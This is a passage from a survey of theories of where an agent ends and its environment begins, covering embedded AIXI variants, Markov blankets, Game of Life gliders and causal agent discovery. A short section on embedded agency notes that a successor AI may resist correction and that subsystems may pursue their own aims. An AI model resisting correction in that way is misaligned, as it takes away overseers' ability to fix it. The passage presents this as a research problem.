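Other work by the same two researchers gradually removes the agent's protection from its environment. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring (2012) let the environment modify the agent's memory of the past, and show that in some environments only truly random behaviour is then optimal. To illustrate, suppose a door opens when the agent presses the left button and later the right one, but the environment erases the agent's memory after every press. An agent that follows a fixed rule will press the same button for ever, while one that tosses a coin will eventually press both in the right order and get out.

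Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remove the remaining separation between agent and environment by having the environment compute the agent. They begin with an agent much like Russell and Subramanian's, a program πₜ with limited computing time and length. At each step the program outputs an action and the program πₜ₊₁ that will run at the next step. Usually πₜ₊₁ would be πₜ with the latest observation written into it. In this initial model, only the agent can rewrite its program.

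In the next version, the agent's code and memory are in the environment. The program only proposes a successor π′, and the environment determines the successor that actually runs. With the history left out of the notation, the value of a program is

V(πₜ) = Σ over π′ of πₜ(π′) · Σ over πₜ₊₁ of ρ(πₜ₊₁ | π′) · (γₜ u + V(πₜ₊₁)).

Here πₜ(π′) is the probability that the program proposes π′, ρ is the probability that the environment then installs πₜ₊₁, u is a score between 0 and 1 for how well things are going, and γₜ is the weight given to step t. If nothing interferes, πₜ₊₁ is the same as π′, but if the anvil falls, πₜ₊₁ may be a program that no longer works.

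Separate actions and observations are no longer necessary, because the environment can read an action out of the proposed program and write an observation into the next one. The environment can also recognize an agent by its code, which it could not do if the two exchanged only actions and observations. For every agent, there is an environment that always gives that agent a score of 0 and every other agent a score of 1, so no agent can do at least as well as every other agent in every environment.

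One piece of Cartesian protection remains, because a separate and infinitely fast machine still works out what πₜ proposes. Orseau and Ring remove it by replacing πₜ(π′) with a probability that comes from the environment's own rule. A program now does only what the environment computes from its bits. The two sums merge into one, and the result is

π* = arg max of V(π₁), over programs π₁ of at most ℓ bits, where

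V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ over πₜ of ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · (γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)).

The AIXI formula has a "max" for every future step, while this one has a single "arg max" over the programs that somebody could place in the world at the start. The initial program is limited to ℓ bits because the best one might otherwise be infinitely long. It may grow beyond that limit later if the environment allows it.

Orseau and Ring's example is a square of cells in the Game of Life, a grid in which every cell is on or off and changes according to its eight neighbours. One part of the square is the agent's "heart", and u is 1 for as long as the heart keeps its pattern. Small moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy it. Suppose the weights γₜ are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A starting pattern whose heart survives exactly three steps is worth 0.875. A starting pattern whose heart has a 90% chance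 of surviving for ever, and otherwise dies before the first step counts, is worth 0.9, so it is the better choice.

Very little of the boundary is left. It starts out around the ℓ bits but may blur or disappear as soon as the program begins to run. After that, πₜ only denotes whatever part of the world the score depends on, which may be the entire grid. The heart may also move away from its original cells. According to Orseau and Ring, only the programmers who write π₁ really choose anything, and they are part of the environment too.

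Orseau and Ring also describe the arrangement as a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which holds the agent. The environment uses this tape like any other working tape. The agent is written on a tape, and the control that runs it belongs to the environment. This reverses the roles that Turing's human computer might suggest, with the control as the agent and the tape as the environment. As in von Neumann's grid, nothing in the material distinguishes the agent from its environment.

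The model is so general that it gives little guidance. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. Orseau and Ring accept that it may be a step backward for narrow tasks, since it hides the exchange of actions and observations that makes an agent's behaviour easy to reason about.

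### What the boundary was doing

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares Alexei, a Cartesian agent who plays a video game through a screen and a controller, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Each of Alexei's advantages corresponds to a research problem about agents like Emmy.

| What Alexei has | What Emmy has instead | Problem area |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed channels, so the outcome is a function of the buttons pressed | A choice that is one more fact about the world | Decision theory |
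| Room in his head for every possible game | A world larger than she is | Embedded world-models |
| No reason to think about or change himself | The ability to improve or replace herself | Robust delegation |
| No parts that matter | Parts that may pursue aims of their own | Subsystem alignment |

In decision theory, an agent computed by its own environment cannot easily work out what would happen if it did something else. Suppose Emmy can take either a $5 or a $10 note and knows her own program well enough to prove which she will take. If she will take the $5, the probability of her taking the $10 is zero, so the expected result of taking it is 0/0, which is undefined.

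An agent that reasons by proof can do worse. One such agent searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get $x, and if I take the $10 I get $y". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof with x greater than y, and otherwise it takes the $10. Suppose P is the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If P has a proof and the agent finds it, the agent takes the $5. P is then true, because the agent does get $5, and because "if I take the $10" is false and a false condition implies anything. The agent can therefore prove that a proof of P would make P true. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, it follows that P is provable outright. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5. Alexei avoids this problem because the game is a function that he can evaluate for any input, including buttons he will not press.

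Embedded world-models are difficult to build because the agent is smaller than the world it has to model. Bayesian learning starts with a list of possible worlds and rules them out as evidence comes in, and its best guarantees assume that the true world is on the list. But Emmy cannot store even one complete description of a world that contains her. She has to work with rough models at several levels of detail, and she sometimes finds that her best theory does not include the terms she used to define her goal.

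The problem of robust delegation arises because an embedded agent can change. AIXI applies the same formula at every step, so it doesn't need to ensure that its later self will have the same goals. Emmy can build a successor more intelligent than she is, and she has to make sure that it respects her goals, even though she may have stated them badly. The successor also has a reason to resist correction, since correction could interfere with what it is trying to do.

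Subsystem alignment is a problem because an agent made of parts can contain other agents. If Emmy wants to save the world and sets up a process that only tries to make money, the process may propose plans that make money but ruin the world. She may also create such a process accidentally when she searches a large set of possible programs for one that works.

Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating the four features as separate. For example, an agent can improve itself because it has parts, and a world much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, in which case the agent no longer has fixed input and output channels. If Emmy had a copy, her choice would also determine what the copy does, and whether she counts as controlling both would depend on where she draws the boundary around herself.

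The scheme is a good guide to the role the boundary played, but it fits some areas better than others. Decision theory and world-models fail as soon as the boundary does, whereas an agent's subsystems can work against it even when the boundary is intact.

### An agent that predicts its own actions

The obvious way to fix AIXI is to let its hypotheses generate the actions as well as the observations and rewards. Wyeth and Hutter analyse this version, which they call joint AIXI. It predicts the whole history with a single mixture of programs, so its own actions become evidence about which program generates that history.

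They then test the mixture on about the simplest environment possible. The agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same digit as its reward. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some infinite sequence of actions a₁, a₂, …

P(rewards a₁…aₜ, given actions a₁…aₜ) → 0 as t increases.

The joint mixture gives ever less probability to a history that anyone could predict, whereas AIXI's ordinary mixture, which predicts only what the environment does, keeps that probability above a fixed positive number.

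The mixture fails to learn this environment because some of its programs stop printing, so the probabilities it assigns to 0 and 1 can add up to less than 1. If they are rescaled at each step to add up to 1, the mixture learns this environment and every other deterministic one, whatever actions the agent takes. The original mixture must therefore have kept assigning some probability to there being no next reward, rather than predicting the wrong one.

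These results assume that an adversary picks the actions. Joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself, so the results do not show that it would behave badly, and the question is still open for environments that involve chance. Wyeth and Hutter prefer another version of AIXI, which uses a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about the behaviour of programs, including programs that query the same oracle. The oracle answers at random when a fixed answer would cause a contradiction. For example, if a program asks whether it is more likely than not to print 1 and then does the opposite of the answer, the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, so the program prints 1 exactly half the time. A version of AIXI that uses this oracle can itself be part of the worlds it considers.

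Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, combine the two ideas. Their hypotheses are *universes*, each of which generates actions and observations in turn on a single output tape, where AIXI's agent and environment were two machines with a tape in each direction. Write υ for the true universe and ρ for the agent's mixture. If there is a constant C > 0 such that

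ρ(h) ≥ C · υ(h) for every history h,

then ρ's predictions of the entire future come to match υ's, with probability 1. The condition is called a *grain of truth*. It is hard to satisfy because the true universe contains the agent, the agent uses ρ, and ρ therefore has to include universes in which something uses ρ.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that a suitable mixture exists, which they call a reflective universal inductor. It averages over programs that can query the mixture itself. The proof is limited as a guide to building anything because the inductor is not computable, every agent that uses it has to start from the same prior probabilities, and those agents can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead.

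The change affects behaviour when the world contains similar agents. Suppose two copies of a program each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets 0. Each copy initially gives equal probability to a universe in which both cooperate and one in which both defect. A Cartesian agent does not treat its own action as evidence of which universe it is in, so whatever it does, it expects the other to cooperate half the time. Cooperating is then worth 1.5 and defecting 3, so it defects. An embedded agent reasons that if it cooperates, it must be in the first universe, and if it defects, it must be in the second. Cooperating is then worth 3 and defecting 1, so it cooperates.

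People have long disputed whether cooperating with a copy of oneself is rational, because one copy's choice does not cause the other's. Meulemans and colleagues also show that a Cartesian agent can be made to cooperate if it gives enough probability to an environment that copies its moves. It would then make the right choice because of a false hypothesis about its environment.

Embedding the agent in its hypotheses does not by itself solve the anvil problem. The version of the agent that plans without limit replaces its predictions of its own actions with the best possible actions, so it still assumes that it will choose well after the anvil hits it. A version that plans only one step ahead uses its predictions for all its later actions, so it can take into account that a damaged robot will act differently. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that almost any behaviour can be a best response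 to beliefs that experience never contradicts. For example, an agent that believes any change of habit would be catastrophic never changes its habits, so it never tests that belief.

### Which programs is the universe running?

Kosoy and Appel also object that an agent in the Cartesian model needs a "bridge rule", which states where in the universe its observations come from and where its actions go. Physics has no privileged observer, so the agent must learn this rule in addition to the laws of physics. The rule may take more bits to write than the laws themselves. It also makes the agent's origins impossible to explain, because the agent takes its own existence for granted.

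In their alternative, the agent is a program, and the question is where the universe runs it. A hypothesis describes both the physical state of the world and the outputs of all programs. A construction called the *bridge transform* then gives the facts about programs that the physical world determines.

For example, an agent may not know whether a program outputs 0 or 1. Under one hypothesis, a lamp is on if the output is 1 and off if it is 0. A lit lamp is then compatible only with the output 1, so the world is in effect running the program. Under another hypothesis, the lamp is off whatever the output. An unlit lamp is then compatible with both outputs, so the transform allows for the possibility that the world is not running the program. In general, the transform can pair a set of possible outputs with a physical state only if every output in the set is compatible with that state.

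This requires the agent to consider a set of probability distributions and plan for the worst of them, because with a single distribution the transform more or less implies that every program is always running. The agent evaluates a policy by supposing that its program follows that policy, but only for histories that the program has really received, so it is not responsible for copies with fake memories.

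Here the boundary goes around a computation, not a region of space. Two computers running the program would both contain the agent, which fits Russell and Subramanian's distinction between a program and its machine. However, the theory implies that the agent can never prefer that the universe run fewer programs, so the destruction of everything is always the worst outcome, whereas people can easily imagine worse ones. Kosoy regards this as the strongest objection to the theory, and when asked how it could describe human preferences, replied that the short answer was "I don't know."

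### When a Cartesian model is good enough

*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact condition under which an embedded agent still has a Cartesian description. It considers worlds like the Game of Life, which can simulate any computer and in which the same local rule applies everywhere. An agent is a finite automaton that occupies some of the cells. The paper proves that if the cells able to influence the automaton's internal state over the next k steps are exactly its input cells, then the rest of the world is a partially observable Markov decision process, whose state the agent sees only in part, and the automaton is a policy with an internal state.

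Over one step, the only outside cells that can affect a patch of 10 by 10 cells are the 44 in the ring around it. Over two steps, the ring is two cells wide and contains 96. Everything that reaches the patch has to cross the ring, so the separation test holds if the whole ring counts as input. A glider that crosses the ring is then an observation even if it wrecks the pattern inside, so separation can hold where integrity fails. A bounded agent can have "wrecked" as one of its states and an anvil as the observation that leads to it. AIXI has no such state, because its definition requires it to keep maximizing expected reward whatever it observes.

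The construction also makes the agent smaller than its world without anyone having to impose a limit. Because its internal state is finite, there are sequences of inputs and outputs that it cannot produce. Lewandowski and colleagues define an agent's *interactivity* as

K(future) − K(future | past),

where K is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future inputs and outputs, with or without its past ones to work from. The quantity is high when the agent's behaviour is complicated but its past makes it predictable. They prove that the greatest interactivity an agent can achieve depends on its capacity. For a practical version based on prediction errors, they also prove that an agent that stops learning does worse than it could. These are the two properties that *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) asks of a test for agents that never finish learning: extra capacity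 should always help, and the best agent of a given size should never stop learning.

In the experiment, the agent observes only its own actions, much like Turing's machine on a blank tape. Networks built from linear layers sustained their interactivity, and larger ones did better, while interactivity collapsed in standard nonlinear networks. This result concerns learning methods and has little bearing on where the boundary lies.

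Researchers also have a practical reason to keep the Cartesian model. Wyeth and Hutter found it so hard to prove anything about joint AIXI that they consider Hutter's original choice of a separate environment justified as a basis for theory. Orseau and Ring call the separation quite successful as a working hypothesis, and note that humans are durable partly because their skulls protect their brains.

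The approximation is good if, for as long as the model has to hold, outside events affect the agent almost entirely through the signals in the model and are unlikely to change its program or memory in other ways. The agent's computation must also have no important side effects, and nothing in the environment should be copying the agent or predicting it from its code. Most of this depends on what the agent can do as well as how it works inside. A chess program that can only send moves to a server meets the conditions well enough, but it would need a different model if it could also install software on the computer that runs it.

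## Looking for the boundary in a system's dynamics

Lewandowski and colleagues first choose a patch of cells and then ask whether it has a Cartesian description. Someone who came across an unfamiliar world would instead have to start from how it changes and look for any agents in it. In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) object to definitions of intelligence that take the agent's boundary as given, because these definitions leave out the gradual processes by which boundaries form.

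### Two coupled systems

In 1995 the cognitive scientist Randall Beer proposed describing an agent and its environment as two coupled dynamical systems, which are sets of quantities that change over time according to fixed laws:

dx_A/dt = A(x_A, S(x_E)),

dx_E/dt = E(x_E, M(x_A)).

Here x_A is the state of the agent and x_E is the state of the environment. The function S describes how the environment affects the agent through the agent's senses, and M describes how the agent affects the environment through its movements. For a parent pushing a child on a swing, x_E includes the swing's angle and speed, S gives what the parent sees and feels of them, and M gives the force of the push. Both systems change continuously and at the same time, rather than in alternating turns.

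One can also write the two equations as a single equation for x_A and x_E together. The combined system has no inputs, and nothing in it marks where the agent stops. Someone who had only the combined equation could group the parent's arms with the swing and would get a different S and M. Beer accepted that the division is somewhat arbitrary.

### The edge of a glider

Beer later studied gliders in the Game of Life, where the rules leave less room for choice. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and otherwise goes off. A cell that is off comes on if exactly three of its neighbours are on. One step of a glider looks like this, with "o" for on and "." for off:

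```
before     after

. o .      . . .
. . o      o . o
o o o      . o o
. . .      . o .
```

The top cell and the left-hand cell of the third row each have only one neighbour that is on, so they turn off. The other three on cells have two or three and stay on. The off cells at the left of the second row and the middle of the fourth have exactly three, so they turn on. After four steps the original shape reappears one cell lower and one cell to the right.

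The glider is not a fixed set of cells, since two of its five on cells are replaced after a single step. Its survival also depends on cells that are off. The cell in the middle of the fourth row comes on because three of its neighbours are on and the other five are off. If a fourth neighbour had been on, the cell would have stayed off.

Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, explains that Beer derives the boundary from "organisational closure", which a structure has if the processes that make it up sustain one another. Off cells next to the on cells take part in these processes, so they belong to the glider too. In the position on the left, the glider has 22 cells, 5 on and 17 off. After the step it still has 22 cells, but four of them are new.

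Another 24 cells touch those 22, and only they can affect the glider in the next step. They can be on or off in 2²⁴ combinations, nearly 17 million. Beer divided these surroundings into those that destroy a glider and those it survives. A glider can't distinguish between surroundings that lead it to the same next state, so Beer could describe what it can distinguish without first deciding which cells were its sense organs.

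This is probably the clearest case of a boundary computed from a world's rules. But according to Biehl, Beer gave the criteria informally and did not define in general which structures count. Difficult cases include two gliders colliding and a structure that loses its closure for a few steps and then regains it.

### Markov blankets

Other researchers look for the boundary in probabilities. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the Markov blanket in 1988 to simplify reasoning about networks of uncertain facts. Let x be the variables inside, b the blanket and y everything else. Then b is a Markov blanket if

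p(x, y | b) = p(x | b) · p(y | b).

Once b is known, learning y gives no further information about x. In a network whose arrows run from causes to effects without forming a loop, the blanket of a variable consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects.

Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, illustrate this with a burglar alarm. A shortened version of their network has six variables. A burglar or a cat can cause movement in the house, movement or a power surge can set off the alarm, and the alarm can prompt a neighbour, Gloria, to telephone. To find the blanket of "movement":

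- its direct causes are the burglar and the cat;
- its direct effect is the alarm;
- the alarm's other direct cause is the power surge.

The blanket is therefore {burglar, cat, alarm, surge}, which leaves only Gloria's call outside.

The surge belongs to the blanket even though surges and movement are independent, because a surge affects the probability of movement once we know the alarm sounded. Suppose there is no burglar and the cat is in the house, which gives movement a probability of 0.1. A surge also has a probability of 0.1, and the alarm sounds whenever either occurs. Hearing the alarm raises the probability of movement to 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. Learning that a surge occurred then lowers it back to 0.1, because the surge already explains the alarm. Gloria's call changes neither figure once we know the alarm sounded.

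### Friston's primordial soup

The neuroscientist Karl Friston made the Markov blanket into a boundary between a thing and its surroundings. Friston divides the blanket into sensory states s and active states a. With μ for the internal states and η for the external ones, the condition is

p(μ, η | s, a) = p(μ | s, a) · p(η | s, a).

Friston's 2013 paper *Life as we know it* looks for such blankets in a simulated "primordial soup" of particles that affect one another at short range. As Bruineberg and colleagues describe it, the particles settle into a blob, and the analysis then goes through four steps:

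1. Record which particles affect which others electrochemically.
2. Take the eight most densely connected particles as the internal states.
3. Find their blanket from direct causes, direct effects and other causes of those effects.
4. Call a blanket particle sensory if external particles affect it, and active otherwise.

In a picture of the result, the blanket particles surround the internal ones rather like a cell membrane.

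Friston's free energy principle adds that anything with a blanket will seem to draw conclusions about what lies beyond it. Free energy is the quantity

F = −ln p(s, a, μ) + D[q(η | μ) ‖ p(η | s, a, μ)].

The first term is large when the thing is in a state it seldom occupies. In the second term, q is the belief about the outside that the internal states supposedly encode, and D measures how far q is from the correct probabilities and is 0 when they match. If the internal and active states change in ways that reduce F, the thing looks as if it keeps accurate beliefs and acts to stay in its usual states.

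### Two kinds of separation

In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) found that publications on the principle defined a blanket in different ways. Friston's 2013 paper defines it by which states directly influence which others. Internal and external states must not directly affect each other's rate of change, external states must not directly affect active ones, and internal states must not directly affect sensory ones. Later work uses the formula above, which concerns probabilities at a single moment once the system has settled down. Biehl and colleagues proved that neither condition implies the other.

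A lamp that flashes red or green at random every second shows how the first condition can hold without the second. A robot and a camera across the room each store the colour of the previous flash. They never affect each other, and the lamp lies between them as the supposed blanket. Their records always match, but the lamp's present colour doesn't explain the match because it is independent of the previous colour. The inside (the robot) and the outside (the camera) are therefore still correlated given the blanket's present state.

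Conversely, a boundary can satisfy the formula but fail the separation test. Suppose somebody outside the robot tosses a fair coin every second and flips one digit in the robot's memory whenever it lands heads. At any moment, the coin and the digit are statistically independent, as the formula requires. But the coin determines whether the digit flips next, and this influence doesn't pass through any sensor.

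Biehl and colleagues also prove that the main free energy lemma is wrong as originally stated. It becomes trivially true if q may depend on the sensory and active states as well as the internal ones, because one can then choose the correct probabilities as q. In one later version of the theory, the assumptions connect the four kinds of state in a chain, so that sensory states affect internal ones only through active states, and it is doubtful whether they should still be called sensory. These objections don't affect models that assume from the start that an agent minimizes free energy. Biehl and colleagues leave open whether the rest can be repaired.

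### Contour lines and mountains

Bruineberg and colleagues object to how supporters of the free energy principle interpret Markov blankets. They distinguish a "Pearl blanket", which is a feature of a statistical model, from a "Friston blanket", which is supposed to be a physical boundary. Markov blankets began as features of models, but some authors now treat them as physical parts of the system being modelled.

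The knee-jerk reflex shows how a Markov blanket can wrongly include an object outside the body. Motor neurons in the spine make the leg kick if the brain sends a command or if a doctor's hammer strikes the tendon. If the brain's command is the internal state, the spinal neurons are its effect and the hammer is another cause of that effect. The hammer is therefore in the patient's blanket, for the same reason that the power surge was in the blanket of "movement". By Friston's rules, it might even count as one of the patient's sensory states.

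Whether the hammer is part of the blanket depends on how detailed the network is. The hammer stretches a tendon, which stretches a muscle, which sends a signal to the spine, and adding those steps moves the hammer out of the blanket. But there is always a cause closer to the brain, and how many steps to include depends on what the modeller wants to predict. Friston made a similar choice with the soup when he counted electrochemical influences and ignored the Newtonian forces that also act between the particles.

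*The empire strikes back* (2021) replies that the two kinds of blanket are one construct in two mathematical settings, and that the principle can be a useful modelling tool even for someone who doesn't believe that blankets are physical objects. This is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but Bruineberg and colleagues consider the position less interesting than the others, though also less problematic, because anyone who adopts it gives up the hope that mathematics alone could determine where an organism ends.

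Researchers also disagree about how common blankets are. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) concedes that they are rare in small systems but argues that nearly all large ones have them. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) uses two standard models to argue that having few connections between parts does not guarantee a blanket in systems that are out of equilibrium, as living things are. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) points to a weaker notion, the "soft blanket", with an index that is 0 for a perfect blanket and rises as inside and outside become more densely coupled. If blankets are as common as the theory's supporters believe, having one can't distinguish an agent from a rock.

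Many supporters accept that one organism has many blankets. *From cognitivism to autopoiesis* describes a "near-infinite regress" of nested blankets and calls their boundaries relative and variable. In the debate over the extended mind, *How to determine the boundaries of the mind* (Kirchhoff and Kiverstein, 2019) uses blankets to argue that minds sometimes include objects in the environment, while the philosopher Jakob Hohwy uses them to argue the opposite.

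Moving boundaries were a further difficulty. A flame travelling along a fuse consists of different material at every moment, so no fixed list of particles can be its blanket. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) attributes this difficulty to the earlier literature's reliance on static blankets. Its algorithm uses the motion of a system's parts to label each one as internal, boundary or external, and the labels can change over time. One of its test cases was a burning fuse. The algorithm handles movement well, but a flame is not an agent, so finding a boundary this way does not show that a system is one.

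### How much of the future a thing carries

Biologists have a related problem, because it isn't always obvious what counts as one organism. In *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2020), David Krakauer and colleagues suggest that an individual is whatever carries information from its own past into its own future. Let S be the state of a candidate individual now, S′ its state a moment later, and E the present state of its environment. They use three quantities, measured in bits:

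- I(S; S′), for "organismal" individuality, is how much the candidate's present state reveals about its next one.
- I(S; S′ | E), for "colonial" individuality, is how much it reveals to someone who already knows the environment.
- I(E; S′ | S), for "driven" individuality, is how much the environment reveals to someone who already knows the candidate.

One can compare a pencil mark, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and never changes, with a weathervane. The wind is equally likely to blow from the north or the south, and the vane points to where the wind came from a moment earlier. In steady wind, the wind's direction never changes, while in random wind it is chosen afresh at every step.

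| Quantity | Pencil mark | Vane in steady wind | Vane in random wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organismal | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Colonial | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Driven | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |

In steady wind, the vane's direction is as predictable from its own past as the pencil mark is, but only because the wind stays the same. Unlike the organismal measure, the colonial measure detects this dependence on the wind.

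These quantities quantify the memory test, much as empowerment quantified the influence test. But they measure persistence rather than action, so a pencil mark gets the maximum score. Finding a boundary with them also requires testing each possible division in turn. There are about 70 trillion ways to divide the 46 cells in and around a glider into inside and outside, and none of these divisions would still fit the glider after it had moved away.

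### Patterns in space and time

Biehl's thesis avoids that last problem by looking for entities in whole histories. A glider is then a pattern that specifies which of certain cells are on and off at step 1, which of certain others are on and off at step 2, and so on. A fixed set of variables cannot represent a glider, because a glider moves from cell to cell and may be absent from the same cells in another history of the same world.

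Biehl's idea is that every part of an entity should make every other part more probable. For a pattern x and a way π of dividing it into parts, the *specific local integration* is

SLI(x, π) = log₂ [p(x) / (p(part 1) · p(part 2) · …)].

The *complete local integration* is the smallest value that any division gives, and x is an entity if this is above zero.

Suppose a world has two cells. Each starts on or off with equal probability, independently of the other, and never changes. The pattern "cell 1 is on at steps 1, 2 and 3" has probability 1/2. Dividing it into two parts gives log₂ [(1/2)/(1/4)] = 1 bit, and dividing it into three gives log₂ [(1/2)/(1/8)] = 2 bits. The smallest value, 1 bit, is above zero, so the pattern is an entity. Adding "cell 2 is on at step 1" lowers the probability to 1/4. Separating cell 2 from cell 1 then gives log₂ [(1/4)/(1/4)] = 0, so the larger pattern is not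 an entity.

Because the pattern covers several moments, nobody has to match a shape at one step with a shape at the next, which helps when two gliders collide and it is unclear which of them, if either, survives. But this approach requires an enormous amount of calculation. Even at a single moment, there are more than four quadrillion ways to divide a glider's 22 cells into parts, and Biehl acknowledges that large systems would require approximations.

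A soap bubble also counts as an entity by this measure. Biehl therefore treats being an entity as only one requirement for being an agent, and defines action and perception for entities but does not define goal pursuit.

### Changing the consequences

One can also intervene on a system and see how it responds. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022), a commentary on Bruineberg and colleagues, argues that loose definitions of Markov blankets hide the difference between inference from observation and inference from intervention. In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues use intervention to define agents. They count a system as an agent if it would change its policy when the effects of its actions changed.

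The main example in "Discovering Agents" is a mouse on slippery ice that can go left or right. It ends up on the side it chose with a probability of 0.75, and the cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 if it chooses left. If someone starts putting the cheese on the left nine times out of ten and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will go left instead. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it won't change its shape if the pipe gets wider.

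Applied to a thermostat, the procedure uses three variables: the heater's switch, the room's temperature and the occupants' comfort. Each variable has a *mechanism*, which determines how it depends on its causes. The switch's mechanism is the rule "on below 20 degrees". The temperature's mechanism is how the heater affects the room, and comfort's mechanism is the occupants' taste. In each test, the experimenter changes one mechanism, holds another fixed, and checks whether the third responds.

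| Experiment | Rule of the installed thermostat | Rule if its designers know of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the heater with a cooler | same | changes to "on above 20" |
| Make the occupants prefer 15 degrees | same | changes to "on below 15" |
| Replace the heater after making comfort independent of temperature | same | same |
| Change the occupants' taste after disconnecting the switch | same | same |

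The installed thermostat is not an agent because it never adapts, but the thermostat together with the process that designs it does adapt. The third experiment shows that the designers care about temperature only for the sake of comfort. The second and fourth show that they care about comfort itself, and only when the switch can affect it. The procedure therefore labels the switch as a decision and comfort as the goal. Kenton and colleagues similarly conclude that, for most programs trained by reinforcement learning, the training process is an agent but the policy generally is not once training ends.

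They prove that the procedure gives the right answer under five assumptions:

- Each separate cluster of connected decisions and goals belongs to a single agent and contains at least one of each.
- Every agent responds in the best possible way to every change, which requires that it can find out about the change.
- An agent that is indifferent between two rules always picks the same one.
- Only decisions have mechanisms that respond to a goal in the way the switch's does.
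- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way.

The procedure for finding agents in a system's dynamics merges a person and a robot into one agent when they share a goal. It can also find more agents than expected. Some learning programs have an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that predicts how much reward they will bring, and the procedure identifies these as two agents with different goals. When the same program is described with fewer variables, it has only one agent.

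The modeller must choose the variables before applying the procedure, and this choice affects the labels. Temperature becomes the goal if the modeller leaves out comfort, or a decision if the modeller leaves out the switch instead. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision depends on the frame, but once the modeller has chosen the variables, experiments determine the labels.

Under this test, a Turing machine's control by itself is like the installed thermostat, because it follows the same table whatever effects its symbols have. A universal machine running a learning program could adapt, but the part that changed would be on its tape.

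### Boundaries that leak

In a 2022 series of posts called *«Boundaries»*, the mathematician Andrew Critch describes a boundary as a directed Markov blanket that need only hold approximately. Critch divides the world into an interior V, an active boundary A, a passive boundary P and an environment E. Influences should travel outwards through A and inwards through P. With a prime for the next moment, the leaks in the two directions are

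infiltration = I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P),

exfiltration = I(P′, E′ ; V | A, P, E),

added up or averaged over time. Infiltration is what the environment does to the inside without going through the passive boundary. Exfiltration is what the inside reveals or does without going through the active one. A perfect boundary has none of either, and a real one has a little of both.

These quantities are sensible for the lamp and the coin. The robot and the camera both depend on the lamp's previous flash, but neither affects the other, so there is no leak even though their records match. The coin that flips a digit in the robot's memory causes one bit of infiltration per toss. If it came up heads one time in ten, the figure would be about 0.47 bits. The measure tracks influence, the subject of the separation test, because Critch compares each moment with the next.

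Critch's definition can grade a proposed boundary but does not say which of several good ones belongs to the agent. Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, adds a way to choose. Agent and environment affect each other only through variables called ports, which form a Markov blanket from one moment to the next. The agent is the smallest boundary that makes the system most efficient, and one of the two measures of efficiency is

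useful work / information irreversibly processed.

Suppose a robot's controller does 12 joules of useful work while irreversibly processing 3 units of information, a ratio of 4. (Real ratios would be far smaller.) Including the navigation system adds 8 joules and 1 unit, which raises the ratio to 5, so navigation is part of the agent. Also including a decorative light that adds 1 unit and no useful work would lower the ratio to 4, so the light is not part of it.

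Work counts as useful in this calculation only if it serves a goal. Someone must specify that goal and the scale of description before computing the boundary. If the robot's purpose were to decorate the office, the agent might include the light but not the navigation system.

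## The boundary as the modeller's choice

Even methods that compute a boundary require someone to choose a goal or a list of variables first. Some researchers conclude that no method can remove these choices, because the same world can be divided into agent and environment in many ways. On this view, modellers may choose a boundary, but they should state which one they are using.

### Exchanging the agent and the environment

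In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel and colleagues point out a symmetry between agents and environments. A thermostat and a room are enough to show it. The thermostat can send "on" or "off", and the room, which here includes the heater, can send "cold" or "warm".

| Latest signal | Next signal | Side that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| cold | on | thermostat |
| warm | off | thermostat |
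| on | warm | room |
| off | cold | room |

Starting from "cold", the history runs cold, on, warm, off, cold, on and so forth. The same four rules produce this history whichever symbols the modeller treats as actions. If "on" and "off" are the actions, the thermostat is an agent that heats a cold room. If "cold" and "warm" are the actions, the room is an agent that becomes warm whenever the heater is on, and the thermostat is its environment.

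The symmetry extends to influence. An agent's *plasticity* is the information that flows from its observations into its actions, and its empowerment is the information that flows from its actions into its observations. Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. Suppose a draught makes the room cold or warm at random each minute, whatever the heater does. The thermostat still reacts to every reading, so its plasticity, and therefore the room's empowerment, is one bit a minute. The thermostat's own empowerment is zero. If the thermostat instead switches the heater at random and the room's temperature follows, the thermostat has one bit a minute of empowerment and no plasticity. When each side has only two possible signals, an agent's plasticity and empowerment cannot add up to more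 than one bit per exchange.

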